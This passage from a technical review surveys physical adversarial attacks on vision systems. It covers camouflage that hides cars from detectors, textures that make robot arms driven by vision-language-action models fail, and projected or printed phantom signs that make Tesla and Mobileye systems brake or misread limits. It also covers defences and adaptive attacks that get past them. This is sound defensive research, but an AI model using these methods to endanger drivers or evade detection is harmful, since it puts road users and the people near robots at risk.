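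Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, set out to fix two remaining weaknesses. Simulated cars and lighting looked too artificial, and a pattern that works well on average can still fail badly from a few directions. Their method has four main parts:

1. It reconstructs the car from photographs as a cloud of small coloured ellipsoids, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, which can render the car quickly from any viewpoint.
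2. It separates the paint's own colour from the light falling on it. In ordinary Gaussian splatting an ellipsoid's colour can change with the viewing direction, so the optimisation could invent a different pattern for each viewpoint, which no real paint can do.
3. It renders the car under varied lighting while a second network adjusts the background to match.
4. It keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of viewpoint, distance and lighting, and practises more on the hard ones. The chance of drawing a combination is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so a score one point higher makes it about 2.7 times as likely.

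The simulated test used 4,320 images, covering six kinds of weather, distances of 5 to 20 m and views from all round the car. Lou and colleagues computed the camouflage to fool YOLOv3, then tested it on seven other detectors. The table gives average precision for cars, with a required overlap of 0.5.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | R-PGA camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (target of the attack) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
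| YOLOX | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| PVT | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GLIP | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Over the first six detectors, the average fell from about 0.6 to 0.07, while FCA lowered it only to 0.48. The average fell to 0.13 without separating paint from light, and to 0.10 without the extra training on hard views. DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues class as foundation models, lost much less. They also detected the ordinary car far better, so the near-total failures occurred in older and weaker detectors.

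For the physical test, the researchers stuck the printed pattern on a 1:24 model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 cm, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m for a real car. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.28. This is a strong result, but they tested a model car at short range, against the detector they had computed the pattern to fool.

### Textures on the objects a robot handles

A texture that misleads a robot arm must work from many viewpoints, because the object it covers turns and moves in front of the camera for hundreds of frames. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction directly into movement commands. The attack changes the object's texture to make the robot's movements differ as much as possible from those it would make with the ordinary object. It can't lower a detection's confidence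 score, because these models don't output boxes.

The usual robot simulator can't be used to trace an action back to a texture, so the researchers drew the object in a second, differentiable renderer and pasted it over the simulator's picture with the same pose and lighting. They also gave more weight to frames where the scene changed quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement had a weight of 0.20.

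In simulation, the model OpenVLA failed 24% of its tasks with ordinary objects, 31% with random noise on the object and 88% with the computed texture. A later model, π0.5, failed 2.8%, 7.4% and 69% in the same three conditions. Painting the object a plain colour raised the failure rate by at most 9 percentage points in any group of tasks, so an unfamiliar look alone does not explain the failures with the computed texture.

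The same work compared the textures with flat patches. In simulation, the patches caused failure in every trial under their original viewing conditions, but in only 67% of trials after the camera angle changed and 63% after the object rotated. The failure rate for the textures stayed between 81% and 88%. On a real robot arm with one colour camera and 3D-printed objects, the textures caused about 67% of trials to fail, compared with 41% to 51% for ordinary patches and 50% to 57% for patches averaged over many views. A patch can therefore work better from a fixed viewpoint, but covering the surface is more effective when the camera or object moves.

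As with the turtle, a distance sensor would still measure the object's true shape. The experiments don't show whether a robot model trained with depth would use that measurement or keep relying on the paint.

### What weakens the patterns outside a simulator

Printed patches are limited by ink, because printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then computed two decals for vehicle roofs, to mislead models that analyse pictures taken from above. The decals shared every recorded setting except the permitted colours, which were evenly spaced screen colours for one and colours that the printer had reproduced for the other.

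Restricting a decal to printable inks did not consistently weaken it. The printable decal did better against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel, but worse against a segmentation model that accepts written prompts and against two of four detectors. The saturation and number of inks did not explain the difference, since palettes that matched on both but used different hues had success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. A restricted ink range therefore changes which pattern works best but does not necessarily make it less effective. However, when a 1.2 m decal also had to avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary cargo design, its success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

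Distance weakens these attacks more reliably, because fine detail blurs together. When each camera pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, it averages about seven cells across the width of a 2 m decal that has 256 cells on each side. Against one segmentation model, Shrestha and colleagues measured a success rate of 69% at altitudes of 19 to 30 m and 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. Success also fell from 29% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero at more than 60° from vertical, though the researchers had computed the decal only for near-vertical views. At ground level, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches aimed at person detectors. Average precision for people rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 m.

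Lighting had little effect on the roof decals but a large effect on some car camouflage. One earlier pattern that Lou and colleagues tested on their model car cut YOLOv3's score to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light. With their own pattern, the score was 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light. Poor image quality can help the attacker. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) added noise to pictures that already contained patches, and the patches' success rate against the classifier ResNet-18 rose from 46% to about 78%. Against a vision transformer, it rose only from 0.7% to between 4% and 6%.

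The patch design that works best in simulation may not work best in print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on a car's roof and strips on the ground around it. The strips worked best in simulation, cutting the detector's confidence by up to 86%, but the roof patch worked better once printed because it stayed visible more consistently. Simulating bad weather while computing the patches did not reliably improve them.

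A pattern usually works less well on models other than the one it was computed for, though related models can share much of the weakness. Textures that Chen, Huang and colleagues made for OpenVLA caused its close relative OpenVLA-OFT to fail 62% to 71% of tasks, depending on the task group. The more distant π0.5 failed 28% to 37% with the same textures, up from its normal 1% to 6%.

Some apparent successes have nothing to do with the computed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals on four detectors, which missed 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had found without the decals. With an ordinary decal of the same size, the detectors missed 1% to 5%. Any large object on a roof hides part of the vehicle, so an attack success rate reported without such a comparison includes misses that the pattern did not cause.

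In the physical test, which used printed decals on two die-cast vehicles, the detector still found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs taken within the intended range. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 13%, and the simulated rate was 12%. At that simulated rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The result therefore cannot distinguish a weak attack from a useless one, and it is not direct evidence about full-size vehicles.

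A single decal achieves much less than the patches in published pictures, which sometimes hide an entire car, partly because a patch can be fitted to one picture. In a test on 24 images, a patch computed separately for each image made the recogniser miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the patch covered. A single patch that had to work on every vehicle, altitude and position made it miss 6.5%. Only the second kind is useful as a printed patch.

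Most of these tests score each frame separately, while a surveillance camera or a car follows objects over time. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the tracker picks the person up again in the next. An attack can also make the tracker confuse two people, which a frame-by-frame score would miss.

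### Finding and masking the patch

With only one camera, a defence can look for the patch, blank it out and run the detector on the rest of the picture. Researchers have tried several ways of finding it:

- Some defences use a network that draws a box round the patch (Adyolo, NAPGuard) or outlines it (SAC, PAD).
- Others follow a rule about how patches look or what they do. LGS smooths areas where the pixels change abruptly, Jedi looks for unusually disordered areas, and Zmask looks for areas that excite the network's features too strongly.
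- NutNet and DIFFender use generative models to find areas that do not fit the statistics of ordinary images.

Earlier comparisons had used different patches and settings, so Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested all of these together. They computed 94 patches with 13 attack methods, each with full access to one of 11 detectors, and built a set of 94,000 images. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 31%. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76%, but their worst individual results were 56% for NutNet, 47% for NAPGuard and 41% for PAD. NutNet needed 71 milliseconds per image, which might suit a moving vehicle. PAD needed about 30 seconds, and on photographs of printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

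Of the defences compared, NAPGuard outlined patches most precisely, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A mask that misses part of a patch can still stop the attack, while one that spills onto the person can hide them from the detector.

Patches that look like natural pictures get past many defences. Against two such patches, PAD and NutNet recovered only 7 to 13 percentage points of average precision, and SAC almost none. But looking natural also makes a patch much less harmful. Average precision stayed above 70% even with no defence.

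Defences that learn from examples have trouble with unfamiliar patches. Average precision against the AdvCloak patch was 4% with the defence SAC. Retraining SAC on the researchers' new collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, raised this to 71%. The same retraining raised average precision with Adyolo, another defence, only from 18% to 22%. Kumar and Agarwal likewise found that networks detected patches from the training set almost perfectly, but that performance on new patches depended more on the choice of network.

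An adaptive attacker designs a patch to get past a particular defence. LGS looks for abrupt changes, so the attacker computes a smoother patch. SAC was also easy to bypass. PAD and DIFFender held up better, partly because PAD contains a large, complex model and DIFFender behaves randomly, which makes it hard to trace how a change to the patch affects the result. This protection is weak, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that attackers can often get round such obstacles by approximation. The resistance of Zmask and Jedi has a stronger basis, since a patch that avoids strong activation or visual disorder also tends to lose its effect on the detector.

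Two certified defences are proven to work as long as the patches stay within an assumed number and size. With one patch in the picture and YOLOv3 as the detector, they reached about 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet and 32% with no defence.

Defences that blank out printed patches do not transfer easily to camouflage. A detector can still find a person's head and legs after a patch on the chest is blanked out, but blanking out camouflage that covers a car removes the whole car from the image. Zheng, Sun and colleagues leave attacks printed on clothes and cars to future work.

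### Comparing two tasks on the same image

Another defence looks for the damage that an attack causes and ignores the pattern. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on every image: a detector, which draws boxes, and an instance segmentation model, which names each object and outlines it pixel by pixel. A box and an outlined object match if they overlap by enough, for example by half, and have the same label. If the detector reports a objects, the segmentation model reports b, and M of them match, the consistency score works out as

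C = 2M / (a + b)

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and a score below a chosen threshold sets off the alarm.

In a road test, the researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern computed to fool the detector and drove towards it from 50 m away. The detector failed to recognise the sign at 25 m and 20 m, while the segmentation model found it at both distances. The consistency check flagged the disagreement in real time. However, the pattern targeted only the detector, and the researchers do not report how many trials they ran. The car logged the alarm but did not act on it.

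Their main experiments, which spread digital noise over 1,000 driving images, show that detection and segmentation are not independent checks on each other. Noise computed against a Faster R-CNN detector cut its mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%. It also cut the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) from 19.8% to 1.5%, and that of a segmentation model with a different backbone from 21.0% to 9.4%.

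Even so, the check separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly (AUC 0.999) for the pair with the shared backbone. Both models reported imaginary objects in the attacked images, but the number, sizes and labels of those objects differed between the models. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit therefore recommend pairing similar models, which also agree more on clean images.

That advice suits noise that disrupts the whole picture, but it may suit a single hidden object less well. Suppose a street scene contains ten objects, and the detector misses only the stop sign while the other model finds all ten. Then M = 9, a = 9 and b = 10, which gives C = 0.95. One of the tested pairs averaged 0.91 on clean images, so this scene would look normal. On an empty road where the sign is the only object, nothing matches and the score drops to zero. Checking each object separately would keep the other objects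 from masking the missed sign, but the check would also have to tolerate the ordinary disagreements that the average smooths over.

The two models can also make the same mistake. Both work from the same pixels, so a good life-size photograph of a pedestrian may well get a box and a neat outline with the same label.

An adaptive attacker tries to make the models fail in matching ways. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit built such an attack by adding a term that rewards similarity between the two models' candidate objects. It reduced mAP from 29.8% to 1.2% for the detector and from 19.8% to 2.7% for the segmentation model. The consistency score was 0.52, compared with 0.10 for an attack on the detector alone, but it was still below the clean average. The AUC was 0.95 when the attack put most of its weight on agreement.

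A better attacker could probably push that figure lower, because the added term compares candidates before the models produce their final answers, while the alarm compares the final answers. The researchers also see room to improve the term. Judging by the mAP figures, this test also used two models with different backbones, so it doesn't show how well an adaptive attack would work against the recommended kind of pair. The alarm is less useful here than it was for the stop sign, where the segmentation model still had the right answer. After the adaptive attack, a car would have a warning but no working model to rely on.

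## A colour-and-depth classifier attacked through colour alone

Researchers first added depth to recognisers to help robots find things in clutter, not to defend against attackers. Mugs, staplers and other small household objects have few distinctive markings, so a program that looks for a mug's silhouette also finds mug-shaped outlines in the background. *Using Stereo for Object Recognition*, by Helmer and Lowe, adds a size check to address this problem, which arose with Curious George, a robot that won a contest in 2007 and 2008 for finding listed objects in a room.

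An object of real height s that spans p pixels must be at distance Z = fs/p, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1000, a 10 cm mug that spans 50 pixels is 2 m away. If stereo measures 5 m at that spot, the outline belongs to something 25 cm tall. The system multiplies the outline's score by how well the measured distance fits the usual size of a mug. Stereo often returns nothing on plain surfaces, so the system averages the readings it has. In 20 cluttered scenes for each kind of object, adding this depth check raised average precision from 0.48 to 0.72 for mugs and from 0.51 to 0.71 for shoes. Doubling the assumed spread of sizes made little difference, so depth probably helped mainly by ruling out candidates of absurd size.

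In this system, a pattern that raises the silhouette score doesn't change an object's size, so a billboard can't pass as a mug, though a life-size picture of a mug would still pass. Later fusion networks have no separate size check. They learn from examples how to combine colour and depth, which matters a great deal when someone attacks the colour.

### The network under attack

Zheng and colleagues attacked RCFusion, the fusion system outlined in the first section. It has two ResNet-18 streams, one for colour and one for surface directions. The system converts the outputs of matching layers to vectors of the same length, joins them, and feeds the joined vectors into a recurrent network, from the shallowest layer to the deepest. The recurrent network updates a running summary with each vector, and a last layer classifies the object from the final summary, which is 100 numbers long.

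The researchers used two datasets. The RGB-D Object Dataset shows 300 household objects in 51 categories, and the test objects did not appear in training. OCID shows objects in cluttered indoor scenes. The table gives accuracy without any attack.

| Network and input | RGB-D Object Dataset | OCID |
|---|---|---|
| RCFusion, colour and depth | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| RCFusion, colour only | 88.7% | 87.0% |
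| RCFusion, depth only | 82.0% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, colour only | 87.7% | 88.1% |

Depth alone does badly on OCID because many of the dataset's objects are nearly the same shape, such as a ball and an orange, or a tissue box and a cereal box.

### What the attacks did

In one set of experiments, the attacker had full access to the network and made faint digital changes across the whole input. Small changes to the colours alone drove accuracy to zero, much as small changes to both colour and depth did. Changing only the depth picture also drove accuracy to zero, but the changes had to be larger. The comparison is a little loose because the depth picture shows surface directions, and changing it by a given numerical amount does not take the same effort as changing a photograph by that amount.

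The other experiments placed patches on the colour image alone, the largest 112 pixels square and covering a quarter of the 224 by 224 image. As the patch grew, the accuracy of RCFusion and of an ordinary colour-only ResNet-18 fell along very similar curves. RCFusion stayed slightly more accurate, but its lead shrank with larger patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the more complex system offers no relevant advantage in security.

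The patches were digital, and the attacker computed a new one for every test image. That is the worst case for the defender, and the roof decals in the previous section lost most of their effect when one pattern was used for every image. But no colour value could change by more than 20 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), so the patches were fainter than a printed one could be. The experiments show that correct depth does not protect the fused classifier, but they do not measure how often a sticker on a real mug would fool it.

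The depth stream's output does not change during a colour attack and still favours the right answer. But the classifier receives only the 100-number summary. Suppose, as a simplification, that depth contributes 2 points in favour of "mug" and colour normally contributes 5. The attacker only has to push the colour contribution below −2. Fusion networks in other tasks have the same weakness. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that an attack on any one source could mislead standard models that combine three sources.

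Even a system that detected the attack and ignored colour would be of limited use on OCID, where the depth-only network classifies about 40% of objects correctly. On the RGB-D Object Dataset, that figure is 82%. How well depth can protect a classifier therefore depends on how much the objects differ in shape.

### Does similarity between layers explain the weakness?

Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause inside the two streams. They conjecture that a network whose layers all respond in similar ways computes a simpler function, with fewer odd corners where a small change flips the answer. To measure this they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers treat the same set of images:

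1. Run n images through the network and record each layer's responses.
2. For each layer, build an n by n table whose entry for images i and j is large when the layer responds to them alike. In the simplest version the entry is the dot product of the two response vectors.
3. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages.
4. Multiply the two layers' centred tables, K and L, entry by entry, add up the products, and rescale:

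CKA = sum(K × L) / √( sum(K × K) × sum(L × L) )

A score of 1 means the two layers group the images in the same way, and 0 means their groupings are unrelated. Plotting the score for every pair of layers gives a heatmap. The depth stream's heatmap tended to show a large bright square, meaning a long run of neighbouring layers with very similar responses. This "block structure" was less distinct for colour. Zheng and colleagues suggest that depth maps contain less to learn, so the depth layers repeat one another and the classifier is smoother and harder to fool.

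This is a correlation, seen in two streams on two datasets. The researchers did not vary the similarity to test whether resistance to attack changed with it. Work on other networks gives the conjecture mixed support.

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. On small photographs, accuracy under attack was 0% for the ordinary network and 44% for the adversarially trained one. Layers far apart were much more alike in the adversarially trained networks, which fits the conjecture. But those networks showed almost none of the block structure that Zheng and colleagues saw in the depth stream.

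The block may also be a poor guide to the network as a whole. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced it to a small group of images that share a simple trait, such as a blue background. When they excluded the most extreme 10% of images from the measurement, the block vanished in all three networks they examined. Images of surface directions often contain large areas of uniform colour, because a flat surface such as a table faces one way throughout, so a few such images could plausibly produce the block in the depth stream. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes how shifting even one image's representation can lower the CKA score between two otherwise identical sets of responses from 1 to almost 0, without making the classes any harder to separate.

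Liu, Sakuma and colleagues give the most direct counterexample in *No Free Efficiency* (2026). They trained pairs of ResNet-18s to nearly equal accuracy, one on a small set of the most useful images and the other on a larger set of the least useful. The network trained on the useful images had more similar late layers, so by the conjecture it should have resisted attack better, but it did worse. On average it still gave the right label at 1.3 steps of an attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs, against 3.9 for its partner, and at 10.5 against 20.9 on TinyImageNet. The training sets differed in other ways too, but the result shows that high similarity doesn't guarantee resistance.

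A simpler explanation also fits the fused network. Colour identifies the objects better than depth in both datasets, so training probably gives it more influence, and corrupting it then does more damage. If so, the more vulnerable cue should change with the task. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, say that networks that choose where a robot should grip are more sensitive to depth than to colour, because gripping depends on geometry. They strengthened the updates to their colour patch to compensate, which improved the attack on two of three networks but weakened it on the third, which was designed for colour images.

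### Rejecting inputs far from the class average

Zheng and colleagues' defence leaves the trained network alone and adds a test on its 100-number summary:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the summaries for each class. The average is the class's centroid.
2. Measure how far each training image's summary lies from the centroid of its predicted class.
3. Choose one distance threshold for all classes, so that about 10% of clean images lie beyond it.
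4. For a new image, find the predicted class and measure the distance to that class's centroid. If the distance exceeds the threshold, reject the image. Otherwise report the class.

Preparing the system takes a single pass over the training set, which requires far less computation than adversarial training. In ordinary use, however, the system rejects about one genuine image in ten.

The researchers also built an adaptive attack. The attacker lowers the score of the true class and raises the best score among the wrong classes, while treating "rejected" as a failure. A hard threshold gives the attacker no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth curve:

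rejection score = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (distance − threshold)))

The defence slowed the fall in accuracy under both whole-image attacks and patches, but accuracy still reached zero when the attacker could alter the whole image strongly enough. Larger patches moved images into the region of a wrong class, where their distance from that class's centroid looked normal. Adding the same test to a single-stream ResNet-18 gave no notable advantage, except with depth on the RGB-D Object Dataset.

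The defended curves need careful reading because the researchers scored rejections differently with and without an attack. Rejecting an image that the network had named correctly counts as an error when there is no attack, but any rejection counts as a success under attack. A system that rejected the same 10% of images in both conditions could therefore score up to 10 percentage points higher under attack. Zheng and colleagues note that accuracy rises for small patches and attribute this to slightly altered images landing far from the rest of the data, but some of the rise may come from the change in scoring. A rejection is also less useful than a correct name to a robot that needs to know what it is holding.

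The adaptive attack was probably not the strongest possible either. The factor of 30 makes the smooth curve so steep that, at a distance of 1 beyond the threshold, the rejection score differs from 1 by less than one part in ten trillion. Ordinary computer arithmetic treats that as flat, so an attack that strays well past the threshold gets no signal about how to return. An attacker could instead penalise the distance itself from the start and steer towards a wrong class's centroid. The attack did eventually reduce accuracy to zero, so it had some usable signal, but a better one might do the same with a smaller patch.

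The comparison with adversarial training has a related problem, because the network with the rejection test also got credit for refusing to answer, while the adversarially trained network had to name the object correctly. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of RCFusion on colour and depth images altered at a single strength, and another on images altered at strengths picked at random from a wide range. Both versions were only slightly more robust, and the rejection test did better. The two methods could be combined, as the researchers suggest.

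### Checking whether the image agrees with its depth map

A class centroid cannot show whether colour and depth belong together. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) had tested this for a different purpose, proving that a photograph is genuine. In their SceneProof application, the user takes the photograph with a depth camera, and a classifier decides whether the image and the depth map fit each other.

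Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on real captures of living rooms and bedrooms, and on fakes made by swapping depth maps between images, shifting or rescaling the depth, pasting in rectangles, or predicting depth from the photograph. A second component, SafetyNet, is meant to detect deliberate attacks on the classifier. It converts the activity of units in the late layers into a short code of coarse levels and compares the code with stored examples. The coarse levels and narrow comparison are meant to leave an attacker without a gradient to follow.

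Without any attack, the system with three such detectors accepted 8.4% of fake pairs as genuine and rejected 9.9% of the genuine pairs that the classifier had accepted. An attacker who knew the internals and used a smoothed copy of the detectors raised the share of accepted fakes to 13.2%, compared with 32.8% for attacks on the classifier alone. Those are good results, but the protection relies on hiding the slope that attacks follow, and attackers can often get round that. Unfamiliar fakes also got through without any attack. The classifier accepted 72% of images from Sintel, a set of computer-rendered film scenes, and a two-detector version caught 61% of those, leaving about 28% of the images accepted.

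The two defences would catch different spoofs. If someone holds up a photograph of a living room, the depth map shows a flat sheet, so SceneProof should reject it. But if someone puts a sticker on a mug, the depth map is consistent with the picture, so SceneProof should accept it. The centroid test might still reject it if the sticker moves the summary to an unusual position.

### Faked depth and attacks on both cues

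SceneProof assumed that depth maps would be hard to fake convincingly. Kawachi and Matsuura (2026), in *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication*, tested how far that assumption still holds now that networks such as VGGT can generate depth from public photographs. Their system checks that a device is at a known place by comparing a new colour-and-depth view with one on file. The attacker never visits the place, but uses software to insert generated depth after the sensor. A classifier checks the two views for geometric inconsistencies.

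When the attacker only estimated the camera's focal length and image centre, the classifier separated real from generated depth almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997 to 0.999. When the attacker had the exact values, the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.61, close to chance. The classifier had mostly been detecting the wrong camera settings, and an error of 0.5% in them was enough to give an AUC of about 0.92. Retraining raised the AUC to 0.70 for one depth generator and 0.82 for another, even when the attacker also copied how the system rounds pixel positions. The remaining clue was that 3D points from the two views did not line up exactly. None of this applies if hardware protects the whole path from the sensor to the calculation.

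Attackers can now target two cues at once. Xie and colleagues jointly compute a colour patch and a depth patch, then insert both into the camera's data over a person's hand to steer a robot's gripper away from it. The robot avoided the hand and then returned to its task in 23 of 25 trials. Their software writes the false depth directly into the data, so the result doesn't show that anyone could build such a patch as an object. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports an average success rate of 99.6% in digital tests against detectors that fuse visible and thermal images, compared with less than 37.2% for plain clothing, random patterns and earlier attacks.

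Some systems, such as *GeomPrompt* (Jaganathan and Vela, 2026), replace missing depth readings with a substitute computed from the colour image. *GeomPrompt* improves the labelling of ordinary scenes, raising one network's overlap score by 6.1 points over colour alone. But a printed pattern that changes the colours also changes the substitute, and the system has no measured depth to check it against.

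## Pictures that driving systems take for real objects or open road

A picture can fool a driving system without being optimised to exploit a particular network. The system may mistake an ordinary photograph of a person, shown on or beside the road, for a real person. A wall painted to look like empty road can cause the opposite error, making the system miss an obstacle.

### Pedestrians and signs made of light

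In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call a picture with no depth of its own a "phantom" if a driver-assistance system treats it as a real object. These systems warn the driver, or brake and steer the car themselves. The researchers tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a camera unit that owners fit to an ordinary car.

In one demonstration, the researchers projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its dashboard and braked to 14 mph. It also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was no solid body for them to detect. The researchers think the car probably braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which one sensor's detection is enough. Such a policy makes sense because a car that waited for the radar to confirm every pedestrian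 would ignore not only phantoms but also any real pedestrian the radar missed.

A driver who notices a glowing figure on the road may take over, so the researchers looked for the shortest phantom that would still fool the car. They put a white screen 2 m in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs onto it at 24 frames per second. They made 24 videos, one for each duration from one frame to a full second. Within each video, the sign started one frame later each time it appeared, so that it could fall anywhere within a second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than about 0.42 seconds (ten frames), but the samples were small. The ten-frame video showed the sign only 15 times, and the 24-frame video showed it once.

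According to the project's web summary, a stop sign shown for 0.125 seconds stopped the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives that duration for the Mobileye and 0.42 seconds for the Tesla, figures that agree better with the experiment.

In the last demonstration, the researchers stood a 42-inch television in a closed campus road to imitate a digital billboard. It played a YouTube advertisement into which they had inserted a stop sign, shown in one corner for half a second. The Tesla, on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. An attacker would have to hack a real billboard to do this, but would leave nothing at the roadside for investigators to find.

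Measuring depth would show that the projected pedestrian is flat, but it helps less with the stop sign on the television, since real signs are flat too. It does not help against projected lane lines, which imitate flat paint. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes a 2026 experiment in which a projector cast false lane lines onto a test track five seconds into the run, and the car's steering deviated strongly from its course.

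### A speed limit in a lottery advertisement

Owners of digital billboards can protect them against hacking, so Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) asked in *bAdvertisement* whether attackers could use printed advertisements instead. In their attack, someone breaks into a computer at a printing house and alters an advertisement before it is printed. They tested the attack on the Mobileye 630 PRO, which reads speed-limit signs and shows them to the driver on a small display.

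The researchers first checked which features of a sign the device needed. They projected signs onto a white screen, some in their true colours and some in colours that no road authority uses, and drove a Renault Captur towards them at about 25 km/h. The device accepted all of them, as well as signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. They conclude that it recognises a sign by its shape and ignores colour and surroundings.

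They chose a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked much like speed-limit signs. They changed a 35 to a 30, because the device recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h ones, then fixed the print to the back of a car to imitate a bus advertisement. When the Renault followed that car round a closed car park, the device displayed a 30 km/h limit. In a second run it displayed 50 km/h.

The 50 is the more worrying result because the device misread a number that was already in the original advertisement. Similar mistakes have happened on public roads. Nassi, Shams and colleagues mention a Tesla that took a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another that took the moon for a yellow traffic light. In *EyeDAS*, Levy, Nassi and colleagues (2022) describe a Tesla that kept braking for a picture of a person on a bus.

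The researchers do not say how many runs they made. The 630 PRO only notifies the driver, so nothing in the test slowed a car down. They suggest that such an advertisement could cause a traffic jam, but this assumes cars that obey the sign automatically.

Each of the proposed remedies has a weakness. Signs could carry a QR code that states their location, but an attacker who fakes GPS signals could make a sign appear to belong somewhere else. Drivers could share a database of signs, but this has the same weakness and also depends on honest contributors. LiDAR has also been suggested, though someone could still put up a solid counterfeit sign. A more basic problem is that signs are flat, so LiDAR would have to rely on the size and position of the surface instead of its relief. For permanent signs, at least, a database seems a better defence against this spoof than a depth sensor.

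### Cars painted on the road

Street artists paint anamorphic pictures, which look stretched from most places but three-dimensional from one particular spot. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used this technique to make a flat marking look like a car to an approaching camera.

The geometry is simple. Suppose the camera is at height H, the imaginary car stands at distance d, and its apparent height and width are h and w. A line from the camera over the top of the imaginary car meets the road at distance dH/(H − h). The painting must therefore extend beyond its near edge by

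L = dh / (H − h)

and by similar triangles its far edge must have a width of

wH / (H − h).

A picture painted flat on the road to look like an upright car must be very long and wide if the car's apparent height is close to the camera's height. For a camera 1.4 m above the road and an imaginary car 8 m away, 1.8 m wide and 1 m tall, the painting is 20 m long and 6.3 m wide at its far edge, which is wider than a normal lane. If the car appears only 0.5 m tall, the painting is 4.4 m long and 2.8 m wide at its far edge. A flat picture cannot appear taller than the camera's height, so an attacker cannot use one to show a full-height car to a windscreen camera.

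Shuvo and Hossain started from ordinary photographs of cars and did not compute an adversarial texture. They tuned the picture by searching for the combination of distance, width and height that most confused an old detector, YOLOv2, and then tested the result on four other detectors.

The researchers ran all the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. They took 25 measurements per metre of distance and counted a frame as a success if the detector reported the false object with high confidence. Their summary score, which they call AUC, is the average success rate between 3 and 9 m from the picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is different from the AUC used to measure alarms.

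| Detector | Average success, 3 to 9 m | Distance at which the attack peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 8 m |
| SSD | 0.54 | 7 m |
| YOLOv5 | 0.52 | 7 m |
| RetinaNet | 0.27 | 6 m |

Rain lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56, and darkness lowered it to 0.63. The attack has an advantage over a projector, whose picture washes out in sunlight. RetinaNet was the hardest detector to fool, but Shuvo and Hossain attribute this to it being a weaker detector generally. They also compare their score with 0.15 for ShapeShifter, an older attack that alters a stop sign. This comparison is not very informative, because their attack creates an object and ShapeShifter changes or hides one.

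The illusion works only when the car is within about 10 m of the painting. At 30 mph a car covers 8 m in 0.6 seconds and needs roughly 13 m to stop, so it would drive over the painting while braking hard, and the danger is to the vehicles behind it. In the same study's simulation of 60 connected cars that broadcast emergency warnings to each other, the false alarms raised the worst delay between safety updates from 170 to 287 milliseconds.

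Measured depth should work well against this spoof, because a LiDAR would return the distance of bare road. Tracking over time should help too, because real cars do not suddenly appear 8 m ahead. Shuvo and Hossain say that tracking filters fail during abrupt manoeuvres, and they list cost and calibration as drawbacks of extra sensors. Nobody in this work painted a road, and real asphalt is rough, dirty and worn, so the success rates are probably too high.

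### A wall painted as open road

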